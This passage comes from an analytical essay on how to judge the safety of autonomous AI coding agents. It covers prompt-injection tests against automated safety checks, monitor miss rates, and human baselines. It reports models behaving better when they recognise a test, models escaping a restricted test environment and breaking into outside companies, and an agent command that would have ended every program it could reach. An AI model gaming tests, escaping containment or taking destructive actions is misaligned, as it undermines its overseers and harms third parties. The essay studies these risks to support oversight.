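Software also changes quickly. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, compared automated checks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its check. Waymo updates its cars too, but a new AI model can differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody has listed, so an AI developer has less reason than Waymo to count evidence from before an update.

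Attackers will study an agent that can move money, whereas pedestrians rarely study how to make a car crash. Trajectory Labs tried to mislead the agents with instructions hidden in material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with the automated check. These attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they can't be treated as 720 independent tests. With no successes, 720 independent attempts would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but 72 would only put it below about 4%. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who tuned them against the current one might do better.

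Another tester, Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved its check, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen, which is encouraging, but the test still included only attacks Apollo had thought of.

Copies of one model can all make the same mistake. If 10,000 agents each independently have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake on a given night, about ten will make one, and the company can plan for that. If the mistake comes from a fault that all the copies share, and that fault shows up on one night in 1,000, the average number of mistakes per night is the same, but all 10,000 agents fail together. A trial of 100 nights would have only about a 10% chance of including such a night.

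A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those, 3,000 clean results contain only 300 informative ones, and the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate rises from about one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence of how it behaves unwatched. Reading its written reasoning helps only if the reasoning mentions the test. The laptop agent's 100 nights of practice have the same weakness, because the agent might detect that it has no power to act.

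In other ways agents are easier to test than cars. A company can run thousands of copies at once without endangering anyone, and can replay an incident with new safeguards. When OpenAI replayed incidents this way, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low severity. One missed command would have ended every program the agent had permission to end on one machine if it had not timed out. Grading such a command by its result would give the safeguards credit for luck. OpenAI also notes that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

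### Which human an agent should match

Anthropic tested whether its automated check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The check did well by that standard, stopping many more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. An AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the check.

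The second comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged sessions that used the check three times as often as sessions that didn't, the sessions with the check would cause slightly more serious harm overall. To allow a comparison across all sessions, Anthropic would need to publish how often the system flagged each kind.

The check should be compared with an inattentive person if that is whom it would replace. Requiring it to match a careful reviewer would keep the worse safeguard in place until a better one arrived. But total harm also depends on how many actions agents take. The check misses about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so harm would return to its old level if agents took nearly eight times as many actions. Business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes, which leaves a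 large net gain in safety for now. A company that responds by running 20 agents instead of one could lose that gain.

For some tasks, an inattentive person is the wrong comparison. A bank would not let a tired developer delete customer accounts with one click, and would probably require two people to agree. An agent that takes over that job should be as reliable as those two people together. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

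Who would suffer from a mistake also matters. Developers may reasonably accept an ordinary level of care for their own test projects, where they can restore what an agent breaks. Their customers have not agreed to that risk, and where errors would be irreversible, the company should compare the agent with the most careful review it could practically arrange. Even that standard may be too low for thousands of agents, which could all repeat a mistake that a careful employee would make once. The company also needs an absolute limit on the damage, like the limit of 50 laptops.

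### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue against fully autonomous AI, which they define as a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Developing its own objectives puts a system at the third level of their scale. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, and one at the second adapts to changes in its environment. They accept less autonomous AI.

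Their most serious argument is that a system that can replace its original goal might choose one that threatens humanity. They also argue that AI models learn human faults such as prejudice and deception from their training data, and that some of these faults may appear only after release. They list 15 examples of misaligned behaviour and other risks, which show that such behaviour occurs but not how often to expect it in a given task. They oppose letting the ban expire once the technology improves, because they think some of their reasons will always apply.

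The laptop agent does not set its own objectives, so the argument does not clearly rule it out. But it acts before anyone can intervene, and the real disagreement is over whether limits set in advance count as "responsible human oversight". Adewumi and colleagues link their position to meaningful human control, which in one account of weapons includes the power to suspend an attack. They consider even a second-level weapon an existential threat if it lacks responsible oversight.

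A supporter of bounded autonomy can reply that an agent cannot do what it lacks the means to do, whatever its goal. This argument depends on how well the containment works. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Access limits are therefore more convincing for a model with modest abilities and one narrow permission than for a model chosen for its skill at finding security flaws.

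A record of good behaviour can strengthen the case for removing live review. OpenAI restored access to its long-running model in stages and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards over the following weeks. Anthropic's automated check can return an agent to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Neither company specifies how long a clean record must be to justify a given increase in freedom. A few weeks without incident may mean only that the agent had no occasion to misbehave, so a useful record would count difficult situations rather than days and include failures that caused no harm.

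Adewumi and colleagues similarly object that a 2022 defence of autonomous weapons that "reliably adhere to the laws of war" did not explain how anyone would verify that reliability. The laptop company can answer this objection for one action, on one kind of machine, with one version of the model. When it installs a more capable model, it should restart the agent's 100 nights.
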